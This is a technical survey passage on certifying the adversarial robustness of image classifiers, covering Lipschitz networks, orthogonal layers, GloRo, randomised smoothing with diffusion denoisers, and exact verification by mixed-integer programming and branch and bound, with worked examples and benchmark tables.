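Finding a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, but an upper bound is easy to compute. If one layer stretches a change by a factor of at most 2 and the next by at most 3, the two together stretch it by at most 6. The product of the layer constants is therefore an upper bound for the whole network. In the l2 norm, the constant of a weight matrix is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it stretches any vector, and the constant of ReLU is 1.

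In the small network from the first section, the first weight matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) and a spectral norm of √2. The margin subtracts the second neuron from the first, a step with weights (1, −1), so its constant is also √2. The product of the two constants is L = 2. At the input (0.5, 0.4), the margin is 0.5, so the certified l2 radius is 0.5/2 = 0.25. This is also the true distance to the decision boundary, because at (0.5, 0.15) the margin is 0.65 − 0.35 − 0.3 = 0.

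The bound is exact here because the first matrix is √2 times an orthogonal matrix, which preserves the length of every vector. The first matrix therefore stretches changes by a factor of √2 in every direction, including the one to which the next layer is most sensitive.

Most matrices stretch some directions far more than others. Suppose the first layer multiplies x1 by 10 and x2 by 0.1, and the output adds 0.1 times the first neuron to 10 times the second. The network computes ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2), which has a Lipschitz constant of about 1.41, but the product of the layer constants is about 100. The two differ because the output layer gives little weight to the direction that the first layer stretches most. Depth makes the problem worse, since twenty layers with a constant of 2 each give a product of more than a million.

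Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, found that the product of the layers' Lipschitz bounds was several orders of magnitude larger for ordinary networks than for networks they trained to keep it small. A useful certificate therefore requires building or training the network for it.

### Spectral normalisation and orthogonal layers

Spectral normalisation divides a weight matrix by its spectral norm, so the layer's Lipschitz constant becomes 1. The training program estimates the norm with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector points in the direction the matrix stretches most. A few steps per update add little computation.

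The power method approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping too early gives a value of L that is too small and a certified radius that is too large. Brau and colleagues point to Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above, as a sound alternative.

Spectral normalisation also divides the smaller stretch factors by the largest one. In the example above, the factors 10 and 0.1 become 1 and 0.01, so the layer passes on almost none of x2. Gradients shrink in the same way during training, so *LipSSD* (2026), a paper on a Lipschitz object detector, uses orthogonal layers instead.

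An orthogonal layer has every stretch factor equal to 1. A penalty in the training loss can pull the weights towards orthogonality, but it leaves them only approximately orthogonal. Many methods instead compute an orthogonal matrix from parameters that training can change freely. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use the formula

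W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and V is a matrix of free parameters with fewer columns than rows. W reverses the directions that V's columns span and leaves all perpendicular directions unchanged. If V is the single column (1, 1), for example, W sends (3, 1) to (−1, −3), which has the same length. W is orthogonal for any V with independent columns. A single block reflector orthogonal (BRO) layer can't represent every orthogonal matrix, such as a quarter turn, but networks of several BRO layers performed about as well as or better than networks with other orthogonal layers.

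Convolutions, which apply the same small filter at every position in an image, are harder to make orthogonal because orthogonalising the filter does not make the whole convolution orthogonal. Lai and colleagues therefore use a Fourier transform to turn the convolution into a separate matrix multiplication for each frequency, then apply the formula to each matrix.

Two earlier constructions, LOT and SOC, have drawbacks. LOT approximates a matrix square root in many steps and ran out of memory on the wider networks that Lai and colleagues tried on TinyImageNet. SOC sums a truncated series of convolutions, and the truncation can leave a layer with a Lipschitz constant above 1.

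These networks also allow fewer choices of architecture. *Orthogonium* (2025), which presents a software library of layers for them, notes that many proposals cover only the plain 3×3 convolution and not the variants common in modern networks. Standard attention, the central operation of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

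### Activations that preserve length

ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it discards every change in the input of an inactive neuron, which makes the certificate loose. At the input (0.2, 0.5), the small network's second neuron is inactive and the margin is 0.4. The certified radius is 0.2, although the decision boundary is 0.28 away.

The three-point example from the previous section shows the same loss. The function 1 − |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and equals 1 at the middle point, so a certificate based on the exact constant covers every radius below 1. If two ReLUs compute |x|, each of the two weight layers has a constant of √2. Their product is 2, which certifies only radii below 0.5, the same limit as for interval bound propagation. An activation that computes |x| directly has a constant of 1, so the certificate again covers every radius below 1.

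Lipschitz networks often use activations that preserve the length of their input. MaxMin takes numbers in pairs and puts the larger one first, so (1, 3) becomes (3, 1). Brau and colleagues cite a proof that networks with such sorting activations can approximate any Lipschitz function with a single output without exceeding its Lipschitz constant. The proof is for the l-infinity norm and does not immediately extend to the l2 norm. Residual networks, which add a layer's input to its output, can do the same with ReLU. Brau and colleagues know of no such result for functions with several outputs, which classifiers with many classes need.

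### GloRo's abstention class

Leino and colleagues built the certificate into the network as an extra class that means "abstain". If the margin has constant L, the score of the extra class at radius ε is

(highest score among the rival classes) + Lε.

The term Lε is the most that another class's score could gain on the predicted class's score within the ball. If the predicted class still scores higher than the abstention score, which includes this term, the network certifies its decision. In the small network at (0.5, 0.4), class A scores 0.9 and class B scores 0.4. With ε = 0.2, the abstention score is 0.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.8, which is below 0.9, so the network returns A with a certificate. With ε = 0.3, the abstention score is 1.0, which is above 0.9, so the network abstains.

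Training can use the ordinary loss, because abstaining is never the correct label. The loss falls when the network classifies an example correctly by a large enough margin or when L becomes smaller. GloRo certified 58% of CIFAR-10 test images at an l2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), seven percentage points more than the best earlier deterministic method. Training used at most 50% more memory than ordinary training, and certifying the whole test set took less than half a second.

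The upper bound on L was still somewhat loose. A search for the steepest parts of the CIFAR-10 network found slopes of about 70% of the bound, so even a perfect bound could have raised certified accuracy to only about 64%.

The theorem behind GloRo is sound, but Brau and colleagues report that a later team found exploitable errors in GloRo's reference program. In one demonstration, the program certified a model on 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded on a larger share of the images.

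### Global and local robustness

No useful classifier is locally stable at every input, because some inputs always lie next to a decision boundary. Leino and colleagues therefore allow the model to abstain, and call it globally robust at ε if no two inputs within ε of each other receive different classes unless the model abstains on at least one.

A GloRo network is globally robust if it certifies each decision at radius ε/2, meaning that no two inputs within ε of each other have different certified classes. If two did, the point halfway between them would lie in both certified balls and would need both classes at once. Global robustness does not guarantee accuracy, since a model that always abstains also satisfies it.

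A global Lipschitz constant can seem wasteful, because a network may be steep only in regions far from any real image. For certifying one image, a local constant that covers only the ball around it is enough. Leino and colleagues prove that relying on a global constant need not reduce the number of certified points. If local constants certify a finite set of points at radius ε, another classifier exists that gives the same classes and certifies the same points with a global constant. The proof has three steps:

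1. Certified points of different classes must be more than 2ε apart, or their balls would overlap.
2. Assign every input to the class of its nearest certified point. Each certified point is then more than ε from the boundary between classes.
3. Use the distance to that boundary as the margin. This function has a constant of 1 everywhere, so it certifies every point in the set.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) build on this kind of result in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* to argue that accuracy, robustness and efficient certification do not conflict in theory when the classes are well separated. Training may still fail to find such a classifier, as with the existence result for interval bound propagation.

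### l-infinity-distance networks

The product of layer constants is often looser in the l-infinity norm. In that norm, a weight matrix's constant is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. Both layers of the small network have a constant of 2, so the product is 4 and the certified radius is 0.5/4 = 0.125, half the true l-infinity distance of 0.25. Leino and colleagues also found the l-infinity version loose and kept to the l2 norm.

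An l-infinity-distance network avoids the problem by replacing the weighted sum in each neuron with a distance:

output = ‖z − w‖∞ + b,

where z is the neuron's input and w and b are its parameters. For z = (0.5, 0.4), w = (0, 0.3) and b = 0, the differences are 0.5 and 0.1, so the output is 0.5. If no coordinate of z moves by more than ε, the largest difference can't change by more than ε either. Every layer therefore has a constant of 1 without any normalisation. Two scores can approach each other by at most 2ε, so the certified radius is half the margin.

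Training such a network is difficult because only the coordinate with the largest difference affects a neuron's output, so the gradient is zero for the neuron's other weights. Developers can start with a smoother distance, such as an lp norm with a moderate p, and increase p during training.

### Capacity and the choice of loss

Limiting the Lipschitz constant L makes it harder for a network to fit the training data. Lai and colleagues prove that a smaller L lowers an upper bound on the network's capacity, measured by how well it can fit random labels. They argue that a Lipschitz network therefore cannot give every example a large margin.

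A loss that keeps rewarding larger margins uses the network's limited capacity on examples that already have a certificate. Lai and colleagues' logit annealing loss multiplies the usual loss by (1 − p)^β, where p is the probability of the correct class after subtracting a fixed offset from that class's score. As p approaches 1, the example has less influence on training.

On ImageNet at radius 36/255, changing the loss raised certified accuracy from 35.3% to 36.6%. A different pooling layer then raised it to 37.1%, and BRO, the new orthogonal layer, raised it to 37.6%. The new loss therefore contributed more than BRO.

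### LipNeXt

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) removed much of the computation that orthogonal layers require. Their training procedure updates the orthogonal matrices directly instead of recomputing them from free parameters. It multiplies each matrix by another that is very close to orthogonal, which takes at most five extra matrix multiplications per update. Small errors build up, so the procedure replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training data.

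LipNeXt also has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with the image edges wrapped around, preserves length only if all it does is shift the image and possibly reverse its sign. So they shift a quarter of the channels by one position, in four directions, and use orthogonal matrices to mix the channels. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

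LipNeXt's operations work in low-precision arithmetic, which makes large models practical. On eight H100 processors, a LipNeXt model with a billion parameters took 8.9 minutes for a pass through ImageNet, while BRONet, Lai and colleagues' network with 86 million parameters, took 10.5 minutes. Brau and colleagues warn that with low-precision training, the validity of the Lipschitz constant depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

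### Does scale raise certified accuracy?

The next table gives CIFAR-10 results in percent. AOL is an older network with almost orthogonal layers.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images added | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136M | No | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | 68M | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64M | No | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
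| LipNeXt | 256M | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | 68M | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 256M | Yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt | 512M | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Without extra data, the larger LipNeXt model had higher certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 but lower certified accuracy at 72/255 and 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute such declines to robust overfitting on a small training set. With generated images added, doubling the model's size raised certified accuracy at the three radii by 2.5, 0.6 and 0.9 points, and clean accuracy by 4.5 points.

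Extra data made a larger difference. The main change between the two BRONet rows was the addition of four million generated images, and certified accuracy rose by 7.7 points at 36/255 and by 12 points at 108/255.

On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate model for each radius. A dash means that they list no result.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images added | Clean / certified, 36/255 | Clean / certified, radius 1 |
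|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51M | No | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86M | No | 49.3 / 37.6 | – |
| BRONet | 86M | Yes | 52.3 / 40.7 | – |
| LipNeXt | 1B | No | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2B | No | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

Increasing the number of parameters from one to two billion raised certified accuracy by 0.9 percentage points at radius 36/255 and 1.3 points at radius 1. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, making a 32-layer network four times wider raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Increasing the depth from 8 to 64 layers raised it from 22.4% to 26.9%, but 128 layers gave no further gain.

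Scale helps on ImageNet at both radii, but the gains are small for the number of parameters added. Hu and colleagues report an eight-point improvement over earlier Lipschitz networks at radius 1, but their comparison included only one earlier network, which had 51 million parameters. At radius 36/255, BRONet with two million generated images came within 0.5 points of a LipNeXt model more than twenty times its size.

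A gap of half a point may also be due to chance. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, list the BRONet and LipNeXt papers among those that report no confidence intervals. They trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in their random seed, and at one radius the standard deviation of certified accuracy was 28.9 points. Those networks used ordinary training and had no Lipschitz limit, so the figure probably overstates the variation in BRONet and LipNeXt. Measuring that variation would require repeated runs of both.

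## Certifying a prediction by averaging over random noise

Lipschitz networks certify quickly, but only if every layer has a known limit on how much it can amplify a change in its input. Randomised smoothing works with almost any classifier, including networks far too large for a verifier. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the classifier on each copy and returns the most common class. If that class leads by a large enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no small perturbation of the input can change the result.

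### The smoothed classifier and its radius

The smoothed classifier g is built from the original classifier f, called the base model. For an input x, g returns the class that f is most likely to predict when random noise is added to x. The noise shifts each coordinate independently by an amount drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and σ is the same for every input.

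Lécuyer and colleagues first proved a guarantee for such a classifier, with tools from differential privacy, a theory about hiding individual records in published statistics. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that the class probabilities alone can justify. If f returns the top class with probability at least pA and every other class with probability at most pB, then g returns the top class for every input within an l2 distance of

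R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The inverse normal value Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. It is 0 for p = 0.5 and 1.28 for p = 0.9. The other classes together have a probability of at most 1 − pA, so the developer can use 1 − pA for pB, which makes the radius σΦ⁻¹(pA). With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.90, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The small network from the first section predicts class A with probability 0.83 when noise with σ = 0.25 is added to the input (0.5, 0.4). This gives a certified radius of 0.24, close to the 0.25 from the Lipschitz certificate. However, the smoothing radius applies only to the majority decision over noisy copies of the input, whereas the Lipschitz radius applies to the network itself.

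### Why the worst base model is a half-space

Adding a perturbation δ to the input shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The proof finds the lowest probability class A can have in the shifted cloud, given only that its probability in the original cloud is pA. In the worst case, the base model assigns class A to points that are common in the original cloud and rare in the shifted one.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, shows how to choose those points. We rank every point by the ratio of its two probability densities and take the highest-ranked points until their total probability in the original cloud reaches pA. For two normal distributions with the same σ, this ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst base model therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and class A is the half-space on the near side.

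Only one dimension now matters. The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x, and the perturbation moves the cloud's centre towards it by ‖δ‖, so the probability of class A falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve below z. With pA = 0.90 and σ = 0.5, a perturbation of length 0.5 reduces the probability to at least 0.61. At length 0.64 it can reach 0.5, where class A may lose its majority.

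The argument assumes nothing about the base model's layers, activations or training. The radius cannot be increased without more information because, for any longer perturbation, some half-space classifier with the same class probabilities would change its decision. A looser theorem can greatly reduce certified accuracy. In *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026), a smoothed CIFAR-10 model and one with a differential-privacy certificate both classified about 81% of images correctly. At an l2 radius of 0.05, the smoothing certificate covered 75.75% of images and the differential-privacy certificate covered 51.65%.

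*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives a second proof, which connects smoothing to Lipschitz networks. If a class has probability p(x) under the noise, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ. The noise therefore limits how fast this function can change, whereas a Lipschitz network has to build that limit into its layers.

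### From samples to a certificate

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Run the base model on a small first sample, such as 100 noisy copies, and select the most frequent class.
2. Run it on a second, independent sample, such as 100,000 copies, and count how often that class appears.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on the class's probability, one that exceeds the true value with a chance of at most α, usually 0.001.
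4. If the bound is above 0.5, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second sample has to be separate because the winner of the first may owe some of its lead to luck.

Suppose 9,093 of 10,000 copies in the second sample receive the selected class. The lower bound is about 0.90, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.64. If 91 of 100 copies receive it, the share is almost the same, but the bound falls to about 0.79 and the radius to 0.40.

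Sampling also caps the radius, even for a model that returns the same class for every input. If all n copies agree, the lower bound is α^(1/n), which is below 1. With α = 0.001 and 100,000 copies, the bound is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.8σ. The cap falls to 3.2σ with 10,000 copies and 2.5σ with 1,000.

Hu and colleagues argue that an error rate of up to 0.1% rules smoothing out for security-critical uses, and that reducing it takes far more samples. The second point is weaker, because when all the noisy copies get the same label, the number needed for a given radius grows with the logarithm of 1/α. Going from one error in a thousand to one in a million therefore only doubles it. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy on ImageNet depended little on α. Still, the error probability applies to each run, so an attacker who can resubmit an unstable input 1,000 times at α = 0.001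 may have up to a 63% chance of getting at least one false certificate.

### The certified model and the deployed one

The certificate applies to g, which votes over all possible noise. A deployed system votes over a finite sample of noise, and if that sample is small, the system can return the wrong class inside the certified ball. Suppose there are two classes and an attacker moves an input almost to the edge of the ball, where the correct class has a probability of 0.51. The certificate still holds, since 0.51 is a majority, but a plain vote over 101 noisy copies returns the wrong class about 42% of the time.

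Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure avoids most such errors by running a statistical test on the two leading classes and abstaining when the vote is too close. It returns a class other than g's with probability at most α, but an attacker can still make it abstain often. On ordinary ImageNet images with σ = 0.25, it abstained 12% of the time with 100 noisy copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. If abstaining is harmful, as it might be for a vehicle's camera, the developer can certify a smaller radius within which the top class keeps a clear lead.

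Running the base model once, without noise, gives no guarantee at all.

### Training the base model for noise

The theorem holds for any base model, but the radius is useful only if the model classifies noisy images correctly. For a colour image 224 pixels wide and high, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical l2 length of 194, about 300 times the certified radius of 0.64. Ordinary training includes no images this noisy. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) reports that an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 model, smoothed at σ = 0.5, had zero accuracy on more than three quarters of the classes.

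The simplest remedy is noise augmentation, in which the developer adds noise of the same σ to the training images. Salman and colleagues combined this with adversarial training in a method called SmoothAdv. Their attack looks for a perturbation within a chosen l2 radius that maximises

−log(average over noisy copies of the correct class's probability).

SmoothAdv's attack maximises the loss of the averaged probabilities rather than the average of the separate losses. Suppose two noisy copies give the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Reducing the second to 0.01 raises the average of the losses from 1.20 to 2.36, although it barely affects the vote. The SmoothAdv loss rises only from 0.69 to 0.79, so the attack can increase it more by lowering the probability for the copy that is still classified correctly.

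SmoothAdv estimates the average from one to eight noisy copies of an image and uses PGD to attack that average. It trains the base model on the perturbed image with the same noise added. Ordinary adversarial training of the base model gave noticeably lower certified accuracy. The certificate still comes from the sampling procedure after training.

### Removing the noise first

A developer can also put a denoiser, a model that removes noise from images, in front of an existing classifier. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and the classifier together count as the base model. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) trained denoisers for this purpose. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used an existing diffusion model without any further training. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns by predicting the noise in noisy pictures.

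The method matches the diffusion model's noise level to σ. At each step of the diffusion process, the model takes a clean image multiplied by √a plus noise of standard deviation √(1 − a), where the value of a falls from one step to the next. The developer picks the step where √((1 − a)/a) is closest to σ. For σ = 0.5, a is 0.8, so the program multiplies the noisy image by 0.89, uses the model to predict the noise, subtracts the prediction and rescales the result. The program makes one prediction instead of the usual long sequence, which would be slower and accumulate errors.

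The denoised image equals the original plus σ times the error in the predicted noise. At high σ, this error can erase the object or turn it into something else. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) uses the classifier's confidence to recognise such images and leaves them out of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) instead search for noise that makes the denoised image most misleading and fine-tune the classifier on the result.

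In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) merged the two models into one, called rRCM. They first trained a network to represent an image similarly at neighbouring noise levels and differently from other images, then fine-tuned it to predict classes. The resulting model classifies a noisy image in a single pass.

### Results from 2019 to 2026

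In 2019, smoothing was the only certified method that worked on full-size ImageNet photographs. The table gives certified accuracy in percent at three l2 radii.

| Training of the base model | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation, 2019 | 49 | 37 | 19 |
| SmoothAdv, 2019 | 56 | 43 | 28 |
| Diffusion denoiser, 2025 re-test on 500 images | 61.0 | 41.4 | 21.2 |
| Diffusion denoiser, 2025 re-test on 100 images | 62 | 54 | 30 |
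| Denoiser and adversarial fine-tuning, 2025, 100 images | 74 | 64 | 40 |
| rRCM, larger model, 2025, 500 images | 64.0 | 51.2 | 32.6 |

Carlini and colleagues originally reported 71% at radius 0.5, 14 points above the previous best. The re-tests got lower figures because they used other classifiers after the denoiser, so every result in this table depends partly on the quality of an ordinary image model.

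Hedayatnia and colleagues report the highest figures, 74% and 64%, but these were measured on 100 images, so each has a standard error of more than four points. The two re-tests of the plain denoiser also disagree by almost 13 points at radius 1. The gain of 10 to 12 points over the plain denoiser in the same test is better evidence for the fine-tuning than the comparison with rRCM. Even the lower figures exceed those of Lipschitz networks. The LipNeXt model with two billion parameters certified 22.4% at radius 1, though its certificates have no probability of error.

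Progress on CIFAR-10 depends on the radius. Noise augmentation reached a certified accuracy of 61% at radius 0.25 and 22% at radius 1, and SmoothAdv raised these to 73% and 38%. With pre-training and unlabelled images, SmoothAdv reached 81% at radius 0.25 in 2019. Both 2025 methods score lower at that radius, with Lei and colleagues reporting 73.4% and Hedayatnia and colleagues 69.6%. Hedayatnia and colleagues report the highest figure at radius 1, 46.6%.

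### Poor guarantees in the l-infinity norm

Converting a certified l2 radius to the l-infinity norm divides it by √d, where d is the number of coordinates. For an ImageNet photograph with σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.99, the l2 radius is 1.16 and the l-infinity radius is 0.76/255, far below the benchmark radius of 4/255.

Other kinds of noise work for some other norms, such as Laplace noise for l1 balls and discrete noise for changes to a few coordinates (or, with suitable changes, words). For the l-infinity norm, two theorems from 2020 show that they help little. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, considered symmetric, continuous noise that is independent and identical in every coordinate. When pA is at least 0.5, the l-infinity radius that such noise can certify for every base model is at most

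σ/(2√2·√d) × (1/√(1 − pA) + 1/√pB).

In the ImageNet example with pB = 0.01, this limit is 2.3/255, so no noise of this kind with the same σ could certify the benchmark radius. The proof uses a base model that adds up the pixels. Shifting every pixel by ε changes the sum by εd, while the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only σ√d. A shift of order σ/√d per pixel is therefore enough to change the vote.

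*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) also allows noise that is dependent across pixels. It proves that noise that certifies a fixed l-infinity radius for every base model must have variance that grows in proportion to d in 99% of the pixels. The variance must grow because the noise has to look nearly the same after any permitted shift, and the l-infinity ball contains shifts of length ε√d in many perpendicular directions.

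Both theorems concern certificates that hold for every base model with given class probabilities, so a method that uses more knowledge of the network could do better. A classifier can also tolerate more noise at higher resolution. If an image becomes four times as wide and high without gaining detail, the classifier can average each block of 16 pixels and cut the noise to a quarter. It can then tolerate four times the σ, which cancels the fourfold increase in √d. Cohen and colleagues make a related argument for l2 radii. Averaging does not help when the extra pixels carry information that the classifier needs.

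### Choosing σ, and which classes pay for it

A larger σ increases the largest radius that can be certified but destroys more of the image. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet tests, the best σ was 0.25 for a radius of 0.5, and 1.0 for a radius of 3. Accuracy on unperturbed images was 67% with σ = 0.25 and 44% with σ = 1.0.

Averaging the certified radius over only the correctly classified images hides this drawback. On CIFAR-10, Mohapatra and colleagues found that this average rose from 0.34 at σ = 0.12 to 1.80 at σ = 3. When they counted errors as a radius of zero, the average peaked at 0.51 at σ = 0.5 and fell to 0.32 at σ = 3.

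Accuracy also varies by class. At σ = 0.12, the smoothed model classified 67% of cats and 92% of automobiles correctly. At σ = 1, it classified 22% of cats and 68% of ships correctly.

Wide noise mostly lands outside a narrow region. In the small network, class A occupies a wedge with an angle of 135 degrees, less than half the plane. As σ grows from 0.25 to 1, the probability of class A at (0.5, 0.4) drops from 0.83 to 0.51 and the certified radius from 0.24 to 0.03. At σ = 2 the probability is 0.44, so the smoothed model returns class B, although the network without noise correctly returns class A.

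Mohapatra and colleagues prove that a class whose region fits inside a ball of radius r disappears once σ exceeds r√(c/d), where c is the number of classes. For pixels between 0 and 1, they calculate that a class confined to the ball around the training images has no certifiable points once σ reaches 0.708. Models with σ = 1 still certify many images, probably because noise augmentation extends their class regions far beyond the images. But augmentation did not remove the imbalance between classes. At σ = 0.5, training on ten noisy copies of each image instead of one raised accuracy on the worst class from 46% to 51%, but training on 50 copies reduced it to zero.

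*Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) calls this a serious fairness issue that researchers must address before practical use. The theorem requires the same σ throughout the ball, so choosing a separate σ for each image does not easily fix it.

### The cost of each certificate

In 2019, certifying one prediction with 100,000 noisy copies took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet on one graphics processor. Mangal and colleagues note that researchers typically test only 1% of ImageNet's validation images because certification takes so long. The copies are independent, so a developer can run them in parallel, as Cullen and colleagues point out. This shortens the wait but does not reduce the total computation.

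Diffusion models made certification slower. Lei and colleagues measured 3 minutes 52 seconds per ImageNet image for the one-step denoiser with 10,000 copies, and more than 52 minutes for DensePure, which denoises in several steps and takes a vote for each copy. Their smaller rRCM model took 6 seconds for the same number of copies and certified 62.6% at radius 0.5, compared with 61.0% for the one-step denoiser and 64.6% for DensePure.

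*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation of how noise passes through a linear approximation of the network, and reports certification almost ten times faster. This loses some of the original theorem's generality, because that theorem needs no approximation of the base model. For prediction without a certificate, Cohen and colleagues' procedure took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image with 100 noisy copies, but it abstained on 12% of ordinary images with that number of copies.

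## Proving stability of a trained network

Randomised smoothing certifies a majority vote over noisy copies of an input. A verifier can instead check the trained network itself, without noise or sampling error. The weights are fixed after training, so the network is a known mathematical function, and the verifier must determine whether its margin falls to zero or below anywhere in the perturbation set. This question has an answer however the network was trained, but for ordinary networks finding it often takes far too long.

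### Why the exact problem is NP-complete

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published a proof that, for ReLU networks, it is NP-complete to decide whether the perturbation set contains an input that makes a wrong class score at least as high as the correct one. A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. It is NP-complete if every other problem in NP also translates into it. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) found and repaired flaws in the 2017 proof.

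Each ReLU is either active or inactive. Once we know the state of every ReLU, all the constraints are linear, and a linear program finds a misclassified input with those states if one exists. The list of states is therefore a short proof that a misclassified input exists, so the problem is in NP. Networks with few ReLUs are also easy to verify, since ten ReLUs give at most 1,024 linear programs.

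To show that the problem is as hard as any in NP, they translate 3-SAT into it. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a small network can do the logic:

- "Not A" is 1 − A.
- "A or B or C" is 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B − C).
- The sum of the clause outputs equals the number of clauses only if every clause is true.

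The inputs can be fractions as well as 0 or 1, so the network needs a test that rejects fractions. The test in the 2017 proof accepted some of them. Sälzer and Lange instead use ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. A verifier that settled every case quickly could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

The problem remains hard even when the network's shape is restricted. Sälzer and Lange prove that it is NP-hard with a single hidden layer, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that it is NP-complete for deep networks only four neurons wide. Today's complete verifiers can take exponential time in the worst case, but NP-completeness does not prove that this is necessary, and many practical cases are much easier.

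### The mixed-integer encoding

A mixed-integer program minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) describes how the complete verifier MIPVerify uses such a program to minimise the margin over the perturbation set. If the minimum is not positive, the input that produces it is an adversarial example.

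The standard encoding gives each ReLU a switch a, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. If the ReLU's input z lies between l and u, its output y must satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a and y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0. Neurons that are always active or always inactive don't need the variable a, so verifiers first identify them using bounds that are quick to compute.

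In the small network from the first section, only the second neuron needs a switch, because its input x1 − x2 lies between −0.3 and 0.5. A solver usually begins by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. The constraints then reduce to y ≤ 0.625(z + 0.3), which is CROWN's upper line, and the lower bound on the margin is again −0.05. To improve this bound, the solver has to try a = 0 and a = 1 separately.

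### Branch and bound

Branch and bound repeats this kind of split until it can settle every part of the problem:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the current region.
2. If the bound is positive, discard the region, since it contains no adversarial example.
3. If an attack finds a negative margin, stop and report the network as unstable.
4. Otherwise, split the region in two and return to step 1 for each half.

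A split can fix the sign of a ReLU's input or halve the range of one of the network's inputs. Splitting the inputs works best when there are few of them.

In the small network, splitting on the sign of x1 − x2 settles the question that CROWN's bound left open:

- If x1 ≥ x2, the second neuron is active and the margin is (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) − 0.3 = 2·x2 − 0.3. Since x2 is at least 0.2, the margin is at least 0.1.
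- If x1 ≤ x2, the second neuron is inactive and the margin is x1 + x2 − 0.3. Since x1 is at least 0.3 and x2 at least 0.2, the margin is at least 0.2.

These cases cover the whole square, so the margin is at least 0.1 everywhere in it and the network is stable at (0.5, 0.4) with radius 0.2. The attack described earlier found a point with a margin of exactly 0.1, so no larger bound is possible.

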